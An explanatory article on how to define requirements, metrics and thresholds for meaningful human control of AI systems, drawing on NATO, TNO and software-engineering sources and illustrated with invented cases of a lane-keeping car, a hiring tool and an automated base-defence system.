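# Measuring meaningful human control: why requirements and metrics depend on the use case

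## What do meaningful human control, a use case, a requirement and a metric mean?

People have meaningful human control over a machine when they can make informed choices in time to influence it and can fairly be held responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from a debate about weapons that choose their own targets. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers now also apply it to cars, medical software, hiring tools and most other settings where an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts with some independence and somebody has to answer for the result. Few people in these debates oppose meaningful human control, but it is hard to test whether a particular system has it because the phrase doesn't specify what to measure or what value counts as enough.

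### From weapons to driving and hiring

According to *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024), the British non-governmental organisation Article 36 brought the term "meaningful human control" to prominence with a series of reports and policy papers from 2013. Article 36 was concerned about autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without human intervention once activated. It wanted international law to require meaningful human control over every individual attack. By 2014, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the term was a central theme of the United Nations talks on such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

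The idea of meaningful human control rested on two premises, which Roff and Moyes (2016) set out in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* for delegates to a UN expert meeting. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The second premise makes the concept demanding, because it means that seating somebody at a button is not enough to comply. Roff and Moyes wrote that the word "meaningful" mainly indicates that the concept still needs a shared definition, and they expected the decision on where to draw the line to be political rather than purely technical.

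States quickly took to the phrase "meaningful human control", and Abbink and colleagues give three reasons. It left room for some autonomy in weapons, as long as people could control them. People without technical training could understand it. Delegates could also use it without settling the old dispute over what "autonomy" means. These qualities suit diplomacy better than a specification, and Liu and Xu report that no definition is yet universally accepted.

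Outside the military, the concept has been used to address a similar worry. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) lists work on automated vehicles, convoys of linked trucks, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and social media moderation. All of these can have a "responsibility gap", where something goes wrong and no particular person can fairly be blamed, for example because the driver had no time to react or the manufacturer could not have foreseen the situation. More human control is not always the remedy, though. Abbink and colleagues point out that a self-driving car is never drunk, and that relaxing control can make people safer.

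### A working description and six dimensions

The most usable description for engineers comes from HFM-330, a research task group under NATO's Human Factors and Medicine Panel. The group says humans have control when they have the "ability to make informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems", either to bring about an effect they want or to prevent an immediate or future effect they don't want. Boardman and McNeish quote this description in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, alongside six dimensions of control that an earlier NATO team drew up and HFM-330 built on.

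A car described by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues can illustrate all six. It keeps its lane, adjusts its speed, responds to other traffic and can normally finish a trip without help. The driver need not hold the wheel but must stay alert and supervise the car throughout. When the car needs a human to take over, it shows a message and sounds a loud signal. It does not monitor whether the driver is paying attention.

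| Dimension | What it covers | Example: a driver supervising lane-keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | How far the user can choose among all the possible courses of action | The driver can brake, steer, change lane or let the car carry on |
| Ability to affect the system | Functions that let the user change its behaviour, at the moment or by setting limits beforehand | Turning the wheel overrides the car; a top speed set before the trip limits it in advance |
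| Time | Whether the user can take in information, decide and act before it is too late | A warning well ahead of roadworks leaves time to look up and steer; one at the last second does not |
| Understanding of the situation | How accurate the user's picture of events is | The driver knows that a cyclist is alongside |
| Understanding of the system | How well the user grasps the system's state and the quality of its information | The driver knows that the camera has lost the worn lane markings |
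| Ability to predict | How well the user can foresee the system's behaviour and the effects of its surroundings | The driver expects trouble where snow covers the lines |

People can exercise this control before the moment of action. NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), the final report of HFM-330, sorts control by whether it is exercised in real time or beforehand, by one person or several, and directly or indirectly. Prior control matters because live supervision sometimes cannot work. An enemy may jam the radio link, one operator may have too many machines to watch, or, as Boardman and McNeish note of weapons that defend against incoming attack, the response may have to come too fast for a person. In those cases, people have to decide in advance where, when and how the system may act.

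Writers differ somewhat on what control includes. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, complain that academics and policymakers often confuse control with oversight. They reserve "control" for what happens beforehand or in real time, which excludes studying the data after a crash. Roff and Moyes, by contrast, count accountability after the fact among the elements of control, along with predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, and the chance to act and intervene in time. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, lists five elements: awareness, weaponeering (roughly, matching a weapon to its target and task), control of the context, predictability and accountability. The six NATO dimensions are therefore one scheme among several. They describe only what a user is able to do and omit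 accountability, which both of the other lists include.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers began with responsibility. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, published what became the standard philosophical account of meaningful human control. (Article 36 had already been using the term for five years, though some writers credit Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven with it.) They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are morally responsible for their actions, and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues restate.

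The first is tracking, which requires a system, together with the people who operate it, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not humidity. If the lane-keeping car gives a cyclist more room because people care about not hitting cyclists, its behaviour tracks that reason. A car that holds the centre of the lane whatever is beside it is responding to the lane markings and not to people's concern for cyclists.

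The second condition, tracing, requires at least one human who designs the system or interacts with it to have a proper moral and technical understanding of it, so that people can trace its behaviour and effects back to that understanding. A supervisor of an automated car who does not know the traffic rules would not qualify.

This idea of control differs from the one in the NATO table. Tracking concerns how the whole system behaves, so a well-designed car could satisfy it while nobody touches the wheel. The six dimensions concern what a particular user can see, know and do. A system might do well on one and badly on the other, so anyone who proposes to measure "human control" has to say which they mean.

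Tracking and tracing are too abstract to build from, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties meant to bring them closer to engineering. They developed the properties in discussions among engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, which also drew on an ethnographer's perspective. They illustrated the properties with two scenarios, the supervised car and a tool that scores job candidates from video interviews. The properties are reasoned proposals without experimental support.

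The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated system is meant to work, such as types of road and weather. The moral version adds the situations in which the system ought to work. A hammer, for example, can be used as a weapon but ought not to be. In hiring, the employer may want less discrimination and the candidates may want a say in how they present themselves. These aims can conflict, so somebody has to write down which reasons count.

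The people and the AI system also need compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. On the road, the danger is that a driver believes the car is in control while the car's software assigns control to the driver. In the hiring scenario, the employer, the candidates and the software may each define "creativity" differently.

The third property concerns ability and authority, and it comes with something close to a formula, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from Flemisch and colleagues:

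ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they are able to do, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. A driver can have the authority to take the wheel at any time but lack the matching ability, either because they have lost track of the traffic or because their skills have faded while the car does all the driving.

Finally, explicit links should connect the system's actions to human decisions. Anyone who makes a morally weighty decision about the system's design or use should know at the time that they are responsible. After any outcome, an investigator should be able to identify the decisions that led to it, which in practice means keeping records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may require more than the original tracing condition did.

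### Meaningful, effective and nominal control

Earlier NATO work, which Boardman and McNeish summarise, distinguishes two reasons for keeping people involved. Meaningful human control serves ethical and legal obligations, while effective human control helps the system do its job. One action can serve both purposes, as when a driver steers a wandering car back into its lane. The two purposes can also conflict. If a defensive weapon has to wait for a person to approve each shot, the approval may satisfy a policy but come too late to stop the missile.

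Meaningful human control is supposed to exclude nominal control, in which a person has a role on paper but lacks the time, understanding or power to change the outcome. Boardman and McNeish connect nominal control with the "moral crumple zone", a phrase they take from a 2019 article by M. Elish. A person in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give a civilian example, a manager who has the final say over whom to hire but merely signs off on the software's recommendations. An organisation chart would show this manager in control, so a useful measure must distinguish this manager from one who reads the applications.

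### The terms of a test

Testing for control requires four more terms, which the lane-keeping car can also illustrate. The details and figures in this example are invented.

A use case describes who uses a system, for what purpose, in which conditions, and with which decisions and consequences. For instance, a commuter lets her car steer on a dry motorway in daylight. When roadworks interrupt the lane markings, the car signals that she must take over. If she does not, it drifts into the next lane at full speed.

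A requirement states what the system, including its human operators, must do or make possible. For example, a requirement might be that "the driver shall be able to take back the steering before the car leaves its lane." Boardman and McNeish add that a proper requirement is unambiguous, necessary, and testable or measurable. "The driver shall remain in meaningful control" may be necessary, but it is ambiguous and can't be tested or measured.

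A metric is a defined quantity together with the procedure for measuring it. One candidate is the share of takeovers in which the driver steers before the car crosses the line, measured in a simulator with ordinary licence holders who have not touched the wheel for twenty minutes. The procedure matters because test drivers who expect the signal to take over would produce a different number with the same car.

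A threshold is the value of the metric at which the requirement counts as met, such as 99 successful takeovers in 100. Measurement alone cannot determine the threshold. Drivers in the simulator may succeed 97 times in 100, but whether that is good enough depends on what happens in the other three cases and how much of the resulting harm people will accept.

### Degrees without units

In those terms, the six dimensions are headings under which metrics might go. Boardman and McNeish stress that the dimensions are matters of degree. The descriptions refer to the "degree" to which a user can choose and the "extent" to which a user can predict, but none gives a unit of measurement or a required level. Some also combine the scale with the pass mark. For example, understanding of the situation is described as the extent to which a person has "sufficiently accurate" understanding, which assumes a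 threshold that nobody has set.

Time can be measured in seconds, but it has no fixed threshold. Roff and Moyes remark that "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the context. The other dimensions lack even an obvious unit. One could count the options open to a driver, but ten ways of adjusting the speed may be worth less than one working brake. One could also quiz her on what the car is doing, but the score would depend on who chose the questions. The ordering of ability, authority and responsibility likewise compares three quantities without giving a common scale for them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues themselves call morally relevant elements non-quantifiable, and they say that judging whether a system stays within its moral domain takes deliberation in context rather than a yes-or-no check.

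HFM-330 tried to turn its dimensions into requirements, but many of them lack numbers. The group's examples, which Boardman and McNeish reproduce, say that a system shall provide "sufficient time", "sufficient functionality" or information for a "sufficiently accurate" understanding, with each phrase in square brackets for the project to replace. The time is especially hard to specify because it has to be long enough for a trained person to understand the situation and the system's state, predict what the system will do, decide, and act. A few of the requirements have no blanks. One is that people must be able to constrain the system's effects, for example by period, area or permitted behaviour. An inspector could easily check this, but passing the check would mean little if the permitted area were a whole country.

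Boardman and McNeish leave each project to do its own analysis, fill in the brackets with measurable criteria and devise acceptance tests, which will probably involve real users in live or simulated conditions. They expect no single approach to suit every application, because purpose, surroundings, time pressure and risk differ. Projects therefore can't fill in the brackets until somebody has described the use case. Engineers on a NATO workshop panel in Berlin in 2021 also wanted the work to begin with that description.

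## Must a metric exist before a requirement can be written?

The Berlin panel on systems engineering was part of HFM-322, a workshop NATO held in October 2021. Laura Humphrey, one of the panellists, said the field needs requirements for more specific use cases and that engineers should attach metrics to those requirements. Johannes Pellenz, who approached the problem as a matter of procurement, wanted a definition of control good enough to write into a requirement for a supplier. He found it hard to name relevant metrics and advised starting small.

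The panel also repeated a maxim that seems to reverse Humphrey's order: without metrics, there can be no requirements. If that is true, Pellenz can't write his procurement requirement until he has a metric. Christopher Miller, who reported on the session, thought the maxim was overstated but broadly right. He said that a definition, a test, a process and metrics are all needed. Humphrey doubted that a number could capture trust, and Miller proposed his own measure of human control.

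All of this is expert opinion. The proceedings, which NATO published in June 2023, summarise a discussion among three panellists that was not based on an experiment, so they can't show whether projects do better by writing requirements or metrics first. But the maxim is mostly a claim about what a requirement is, so we can assess much of it by argument.

### The case for the maxim

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

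1. A requirement must be verifiable, meaning that somebody can check whether the system meets it.
2. Nobody can verify a requirement without a metric.
3. So without a metric, there is no requirement.

Most engineers would accept that requirements must be verifiable. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the international standard for requirements engineering, calls for requirements to be complete, unambiguous, singular and verifiable, according to *ReqSeek* (2026). The *Software Requirements* chapter of SWEBOK, a reference guide to software engineering, describes verifiability as an essential property of all software requirements, though it notes that some are difficult or costly to verify. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) applies the same rule to ethics. It recommends that every ethical requirement have acceptance criteria, and that developers revise or remove any requirement that nobody can check.

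Removing a requirement is risky, however. The catalogue notes that some ethical requirements, such as those about human-centred values, are hard to validate with numbers. If the makers of the lane-keeping car deleted every requirement they could not measure, they would keep the one about setting a top speed but might lose the one about the driver understanding what the car is doing. The car could then pass every remaining test even if the driver did not understand it. Developers should revise a requirement this important rather than remove it, even if the revised version relies partly on somebody's judgement.

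### Verification without a number

The weak step is the claim that verification needs a metric. Engineers using NASA's checklist *How to Write a Good Requirement* check whether a system can be "tested, demonstrated, inspected, or analyzed" to show that it satisfies its requirements. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists similar methods: inspection, static analysis (examining software without running it), dynamic testing and simulation.

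Several of these methods can give a yes or no answer without measuring a quantity. An engineer can inspect the car's design to check that the driver can switch off lane-keeping. A test driver can demonstrate that turning the wheel overrides the software. In formal verification, a form of analysis that *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) describes, engineers build a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings and check whether the model satisfies a requirement written in logic. *ReqSeek* gives the example of an invoice system that "shall display pending customer invoices in ascending order of invoice due date", which anyone can check by looking at the screen.

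A defender of the maxim could count a yes-or-no answer as a metric with two values. The maxim would then mean only that a requirement needs a check, which is true but gives Pellenz no reason to wait for a number. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), the text of standard 29148, encourages this broad reading. It defines a condition on a requirement as a "measurable qualitative or quantitative attribute", so something can be measurable there without having a number.

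*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* also discusses a stronger view, held by some writers, that a requirement's fit criterion, the test of whether a solution satisfies it, is the requirement itself. On this view, "the driver shall be able to take back the steering in time" has no definite meaning until somebody adds a figure such as 99 takeovers in 100. The view has some appeal, since two engineers could both sign that sentence and then disagree about whether a given car meets it. But it makes it hard to explain how a fit criterion could be bad. People can criticise a test for missing what the driver needs only if they have some idea of that need apart from the test.

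A number does not guarantee that a requirement is verifiable. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* criticises some published fit criteria as vague because they involve percentages over unbounded spaces. "Drivers shall take over successfully in 99% of cases" has the same fault. Nobody can examine all cases, and the sentence doesn't specify which drivers, which roads or how many trials would be enough. The same work reports a more practical criterion from an older IEEE standard, under which a requirement is verifiable if a finite, cost-effective procedure exists for determining whether the system meets it. This criterion still leaves room for dispute, because the standard apparently counted a vague requirement as verifiable without a clear basis for doing so.

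The maxim does hold for performance requirements, which are a large class. *Stakeholder Requirements Definition*, in the systems engineering reference guide SEBoK, separates functional requirements, which describe qualitatively what a system does, from performance requirements, which define quantitatively how well it does it and under what conditions. A requirement that the driver can override the car is functional. It becomes a performance requirement, and takes measurement to check, if it specifies that she can do so before the car leaves its lane, after twenty minutes without touching the wheel. Nominal control can satisfy many functional requirements, since a person may have a working override but no time to use it. The requirements that separate meaningful from nominal control are therefore often performance requirements, which is a good reason to accept Miller's verdict on the maxim.

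### Drafting before measuring

Even for performance requirements, the argument shows only that a requirement must eventually have a metric, not that the metric must come first. Engineers routinely leave a gap in a requirement and fill it later. NASA's procedure for this is to avoid writing just "To Be Determined" where possible and preferably give a best estimate marked "To Be Resolved", along with the rationale, the work needed to settle the value, the person responsible and a deadline.

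An invented draft requirement for the lane-keeping car might read: "The car shall warn the driver at least 10 seconds (To Be Resolved) before the lane markings end." Its writers would add a note that the 10 seconds is a guess, and that the simulator team must test it with ordinary drivers and report by March. Designers can already use the draft to start asking whether the car's sensors can detect roadworks that far ahead, but nobody should accept a finished car based on a draft.

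The sample requirements from HFM-330 are at this stage too. NASA's list of unverifiable terms includes "sufficient", along with "adequate", "appropriate", "quickly" and most other words ending in "-ly". "Sufficient time" would fail that check, so a project that copies the phrase still needs an estimate, a person responsible and a date.

NASA's checklist raises another difficulty for human control, because it warns that sentences beginning "The operator shall" are almost always descriptions of operations, not requirements on a product. This matters to a buyer because a supplier can deliver a car that warns early but not an attentive driver. Yet the requirement has to cover the driver too, since a warning that nobody can act on provides no control. Standard 29148 allows an individual operator, combined with knowledge, skills and procedures, to count as an element of the system. The buyer can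 then give the supplier a requirement about the warning and test the takeover with car and driver together.

Even a finished requirement will leave some uncertainty. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* cautions that it may be impossible to prove with 100% certainty that a system built on machine learning meets its requirements, however well they are written. It recommends defining a threshold of acceptability as clearly as possible, or fully justifying any shortfall.

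### From a goal to a metric

*The Goal Question Metric Approach*, by Basili, Caldiera and Rombach, describes a well-known method for deciding what to measure in software engineering. An organisation first states a goal, then writes questions whose answers would show whether it has reached the goal, and only then picks metrics to answer those questions. The method began as a way to evaluate defects in projects at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center.

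A goal has a purpose, an issue, an object and a viewpoint. In the example that Basili and colleagues work through, a company wants to improve (purpose) the timeliness (issue) of its handling of change requests (object), as seen by the project manager (viewpoint). The main questions and metrics are these:

| Question | Metrics |
|---|---|
| How fast does the company process change requests now? | Average cycle time; standard deviation; share of cases over the upper limit |
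| Do people actually follow the documented process? | Project manager's rating; share of exceptions that reviews identify |
| How far does the actual time differ from the estimate? | Percentage gap between current and estimated averages; project manager's evaluation |
| Is performance improving? | Current average as a percentage of the baseline average |
| Is the project manager satisfied with current performance? | Project manager's evaluation |

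The question about the documented process is relevant to nominal control, since a documented procedure can give a person the final say even if nobody follows it. The table also includes opinions. Basili and colleagues accept subjective metrics, which depend on who is judging as well as what is being judged, and recommend relying on them more when what is being measured is informal or unstable. Subjective metrics therefore suit human control, which has no agreed definition. Pellenz may have found metrics hard to name partly because objective ones are hard to name.

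A slide presentation from Fraunhofer (2007), a German research organisation, adds a context to each goal, so that it applies to a particular environment. For the car, a goal might be to analyse the takeover procedure, for the purpose of evaluation, with respect to the time it allows, from the driver's point of view, in the context of roadworks on a dry motorway. If the context were roadworks in snow, the goal would be different and might need different questions. Humphrey's specific use cases would supply this context.

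The evidence for the method comes mostly from experience. Basili and colleagues refer to many industrial studies in support of working from goals down to metrics, and name Hewlett-Packard and Motorola among the organisations that have used their approach. Queen Mary University of London's *Measurement Frameworks and Standards* attributes the failure of many software metrics programmes to poorly defined or missing objectives. This is reasonable support for starting with a goal, but it comes from managing software projects, and a cycle time is much easier to define than a driver's understanding. The method also cannot guarantee that people ask the right questions, and Basili and colleagues expect every such model to need refinement.

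### When the convenient metric comes first

Basili and colleagues reject working from available data up to goals, because software has so many observable characteristics that nobody can tell which to use, or how to interpret them, without a goal. Starting from available data could also go wrong when measuring human control.

Suppose a manager has the final say over whom to hire, and software gives her recommendations on 200 applicants. The software's logs record how often she overrules it. Because that number is already available, the company writes a requirement around it: "The manager shall overrule at least 5% of recommendations." A manager who reads nothing and reverses every twentieth recommendation passes, while one who reads all 200 applications and disagrees with the software four times scores 2% and fails. The requirement is unambiguous, verifiable and easy to check, but it rewards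 the manager whose control is only nominal.

Starting from the goal would lead to other questions, such as whether the manager notices when the software is wrong. To answer that, the company could plant applications with deliberately bad recommendations and count how many she catches. The overruling rate might still be a useful warning sign, for instance if it stayed at zero for a year. Basili and colleagues advise using existing data as far as possible when it is available and reliable, but they give that advice for the stage after the questions are written.

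### Starting from the test

For systems that learn from data, there is a serious argument for working closer to the maxim's order. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that such a system's surroundings are too complex and diverse for engineers to readily turn a description of what it should do into requirements. It proposes "a kind of test-driven requirements engineering", which begins with a statistical model of what the system will encounter. Engineers can then attach a quality criterion directly. Its example is a system required to use images to distinguish dogs from cats in Germany with 90% reliability. The model describes statistically what those dogs and cats will look like, and testers draw their test cases from it.

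This is a real alternative to writing the requirement first, and it fixes the problem of percentages over unbounded spaces because the model specifies the population that the 90% refers to. But somebody still has to decide that the system is for dogs and cats in Germany before anyone can build the model, so this approach doesn't start from a metric alone either. To use it for the car's takeover warning, engineers would have to model the drivers as well as the roads, including how many drivers are looking at a phone when the signal sounds. They could collect those figures only after deciding which drivers and roads the requirement covers.

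## How is a use case turned into requirements and metrics?

Engineers usually start by describing a use of the system. They identify the moments when someone's choice could change the outcome and ask what would happen if human control failed at each one. They then write requirements to guard against those failures, and give each requirement a metric, a threshold, a test method and a list of records to keep. Safety engineers already do something similar for brakes and valves, but here a person's inability to influence the outcome counts as a fault in the system, even when every component works.

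The proceedings of the Berlin workshop contain a fictional scenario that shows why requirements and metrics depend on the use case. An AI system defending a military base estimates the probability that each approaching vehicle is a threat. Above 70%, it attacks without human confirmation. Between 5% and 70%, it requests confirmation from a human lookout. A vehicle scores 61% when it is three seconds away. The lookout is unsure but confirms the threat, and the system kills the driver, who was making a delivery.

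The software followed its rules, the confirm button worked, and the lookout pressed it, so the attack would be logged as authorised by a human. If the only requirement had been that a person confirm every attack in the middle band, the system would have met it.

### From the story to the decisions

To define the use case, engineers would need more than the two score limits. They would need to know what the base is protecting, who uses the road, how fast drivers go, and what weapon the system fires. They would also need a list of the people involved, including the lookout, the commander, whoever chose the 5% and 70% limits, the instructors, the supplier, and the soldiers inside the base. The list should also include the drivers, who never agreed to any of this and bear the worst of the system's errors.

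The engineers should also write down whether the human is there to help the system do its job or to meet ethical and legal obligations, because the reason affects the metric. If the base posts a lookout to catch the software's mistakes, testers should count how many the lookout catches. If the lookout is there because lawyers want a person to weigh the harm to civilians, testers should check what the lookout can learn about who is in the vehicle.

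Much of the published method for this work comes from TNO, a Dutch organisation for applied research. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) advise analysts to work with domain experts and ask who makes moral decisions and when, what those people need to know, what information they have, and how much time pressure they face. They define a moral decision as any decision that affects human values, such as safety or privacy. They also advise writing scenarios in which everything goes to plan and scenarios in which things go wrong. At the base, the first kind might include a supply truck that arrives on schedule and scores 2%, and the second kind would include the delivery driver.

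A critical decision point is a moment in the use case when a person's choice can change the outcome. Van Diggelen and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for points where values conflict. The obvious one at the base comes three seconds before the vehicle arrives, when the lookout answers the prompt, but there are others before it. A minute earlier, the driver might have slowed down or turned round if a sign or a light had signalled them to. Earlier that day, a commander presumably decided to have the system on, and could have given the lookout a list of expected deliveries. Before that, people decided where to put barriers, trained the lookout, and chose the two score limits.

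Armed forces normally spread responsibility over this many people. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that lists 24 stages, starting with a political decision to go to war and ending with the execution of an attack. They conclude that no single person makes the moral decisions, and that people at each level decide with the information they have at the time.

No person makes a decision when a vehicle scores above 70%. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether the machine is carrying out a moral decision people have already made or making one itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues, who draw this distinction, place a guided torpedo in the first group. They are less sure about a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature, or an uncrewed vessel that neutralises whatever it classifies as a threat, and they say the boundary depends on expert judgement.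 The base's system looks more like the vessel than the torpedo. "The machine shall make no moral decisions" would therefore be a poor requirement, because two experts could examine this system and disagree about whether it complies.

### What could go wrong

In a hazard analysis, engineers ask what in a design could fail, what would cause the failure, and what effects it would have. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a version for teams of people and machines. ("Left shifting" means doing the analysis earlier in development.) The analyst draws the activities of the person and the machine side by side and marks each place where one passes information to the other. The analyst then applies a general list of failure types to each place, adapts the list to the application, and traces each failure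 back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Larwood and colleagues use the example of an invented AI tool that advises air traffic controllers on the order in which aircraft should land. In December 2023, a controller with a heavy workload missed an opportunity to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency, and this incident inspired the example. The researchers consider what happens if the tool's recommendation keeps changing, makes no sense to the controller, or takes too long to understand. Controllers might learn to ignore the tool, which the researchers call disuse, or follow advice they don't understand, which the researchers call misuse.

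The lookout's prompt can fail in the same ways. A score of 61% doesn't show what made the vehicle suspicious, and the lookout has only three seconds to find out. Confirming while unsure counts as misuse in Larwood and colleagues' terms, though the word seems harsh for somebody in that position.

Tracing the failure back also raises questions about the score. Vehicles like this one may have been rare in the data developers used to build the system, so the score could be least reliable for the vehicles that most need a careful look. The score may also be unstable. Larwood and colleagues describe a light that turns green above 50% and red otherwise, so small fluctuations around 50% keep flipping it. At the base, if a vehicle's score hovered around 70%, the system would flip between a question to the lookout and an attack. Their remedy for the light is hysteresis, which means using different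 limits for switching on and off. The base's designers could similarly make the system wait until a score has stayed above 70% for a full second, but that would use up one of the three seconds.

This kind of analysis takes little effort and would probably have caught the problem with the lookout. Larwood and colleagues, who work at the engineering firm Synoptix, propose and illustrate a method, but they report no trial in which analysts who used it found more hazards than analysts who didn't.

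The Berlin panel also spoke of a "moral hazard analysis", which presumably means looking for moral failures as systematically as analysts look for physical ones. (Economists use "moral hazard" differently, to mean the tendency to take more risks when other people bear the consequences.) An ordinary hazard analysis might record the driver's death as a false alarm with a fatal consequence. A moral hazard analysis would also record that nobody made a decision they could properly answer for, that the lookout will probably be blamed anyway, and that the driver bore a risk for the soldiers' benefit without having any say in it.

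TNO's nearest equivalent is moral risk analysis. Analysts list the values at stake and go through each scenario to find where people must sacrifice one value for another. Van Diggelen and colleagues would typically involve military personnel, ethicists and representatives of civilians. They also want them immersed in the scenario, for instance through a step-by-step walkthrough or virtual reality, so that they appreciate the conflict. That seems wise, because it is easy to approve a 70% limit from a table of numbers. Yet even if the scores are perfectly accurate, about 30 in every 100 vehicles that score just over 70% are harmless, and the system attacks all 100 without human approval.

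In *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, a TNO position paper, Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023) propose that a team of stakeholders decide whether a system is under meaningful human control. The team could include lawyers, ethicists, military users, engineers and non-governmental organisations, all with a mandate to decide. It assesses the risks of unintentional harm in one specific context and states the goals and values that apply there. It may then choose a "harm model", which can be anything from a few rules to a mathematical representation of those values. The team makes its judgement after verification and validation, and repeats the exercise periodically.

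This is a better way to choose the 70% figure than leaving it to the supplier. But the result depends heavily on who is on the team, and a team for the base could include no local drivers. Elands and colleagues expect that a government would probably choose the members, and acknowledge that no institution yet exists to judge whether a team adequately represents everyone with a stake.

### Four requirements for the base

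Each requirement should answer a failure that the analysis found. The table gives four examples. The percentages in the threshold column are invented.

| Failure | Requirement | Metric and threshold | Test method | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lookout has no time to judge | The lookout shall answer each prompt before the last moment at which the system can act | Share of prompts that lookouts answer in time: 95% | Simulated approaches at the speeds people drive on this road, with lookouts from the normal roster | Time of each prompt and answer; recording of the screen |
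| The lookout answers in time but guesses | The lookout shall reject attacks on harmless vehicles and confirm attacks on hostile ones | Share of correct answers, separately for harmless and hostile vehicles: 95% each | A mix of vehicles whose status the testers know and the lookout doesn't | Each answer; the vehicle's true status; what the lookout could see |
| Doubt or silence leads to an attack | Between 5% and 70%, the system shall attack only after a "yes", and shall treat "unsure" or no answer as "no" | Attacks without a "yes": none | Inspection of the design, then a demonstration of every possible answer | Design documents; software version; test log |
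| Nobody foresaw what the score limits would do | The commander shall be able to predict how the system will treat typical local vehicles before approving the limits | Share of vehicles for which the commander correctly predicts "attack", "ask" or "ignore": 90% | An exercise with recordings of local traffic | The predictions; the signed approval; the reasons for the limits |

The time and judgement requirements have to be used together. A lookout who presses "no" the instant a prompt appears will always answer in time and will be right about every harmless vehicle, but wrong about every hostile one. Only the results for hostile vehicles would show the problem, so testers have to count the two kinds separately.

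The rule about doubt, by contrast, involves no measurement, and an engineer could check it in an afternoon. It might have saved the driver, since a lookout in doubt could have pressed "unsure". But it would also let through an attacker who scores 61% whenever a lookout hesitates. By writing "no" into that requirement, the base shifts the risk of doubt from drivers to soldiers, and engineers shouldn't make that choice on their own.

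A threshold of 95% allows lookouts to approve attacks on 5 in every 100 harmless vehicles that trigger a prompt. If ten harmless vehicles a day triggered one, the system would kill an innocent driver every two days on average. At 99.9%, it would still kill one every hundred days. No commander could defend either rate of deaths, and lookouts are unlikely to do much better than 99.9%. So the base has to reduce how often anyone faces this decision, as well as help people get it right.

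### When the lookout needs six seconds

Suppose testers find that a trained lookout needs six seconds (another invented figure) to spot the vehicle, read the score, decide and press a button. The vehicle in the scenario is three seconds away, so the confirmation step fails its time requirement by three seconds, however calm the lookout is. A clearer screen that saved two seconds would still leave the lookout one second short. If six seconds is only the average, many lookouts will need longer, so the designers should plan for the slower ones.

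Meaningful control over this attack therefore has to come from earlier decisions. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that researchers in Denmark compiled with 49 stakeholders, recommends more generally that people set objectives and limits for a military AI system early in its life, because this strengthens their ability to make meaningful choices later. The recommendation rests on the stakeholders' experience and expertise, but at the base it also follows from subtraction.

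The most direct fix is to prompt the lookout sooner. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers about 42 metres in three seconds, so the system would have to prompt the lookout at 83 metres to allow six seconds. If its sensors can't score a vehicle that far away, the base can slow the traffic. Staggered barriers that force drivers down to 15 km/h would give the lookout ten seconds over the same 42 metres. A flashing light or a loudspeaker further up the road would also give the driver a decision to make, and the driver's response would provide information that the lookout can't get from a score.

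Changing the score limits is riskier. Raising the lower limit from 5% to 20% would reduce the number of prompts but would not help a driver who scores 61%. Lowering the upper limit to 60% would solve the timing problem by removing the lookout, but the system would kill the same driver sooner. An earlier decision helps only if it is a better one. The commander might instead rule that the system must hold fire on any vehicle below 70% that arrives with less than six seconds' notice, and rely on a barrier to stop an attacker.

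Training may also shorten the six-second reaction time, and instructors can teach lookouts to treat doubt as a "no". But however much it trains them, the base should not count on halving their reaction time, and it would have to repeat the test to measure the effect.

Van Diggelen and colleagues note that people who decide beforehand have more time to deliberate but less accurate information about the situation. For example, a commander who sets a rule on Monday doesn't know who will be driving to the base on Thursday. The researchers think it is typically best for people to make moral decisions in advance as far as possible and adjust them at the last minute.

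### Choosing a pattern of control

TNO's team design patterns are reusable templates for dividing work between people and machines. In the 2023 chapter, the patterns show who does the morally sensitive tasks and when. Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate two of them with a surveillance drone that may come across civilians and would invade their privacy by flying low. In one, a person monitors the drone and takes over when civilians appear. In the other, a person sets a rule before the mission against flying low over civilians, and the drone follows it. Another pattern combines advance instructions with a human decision at the last moment.

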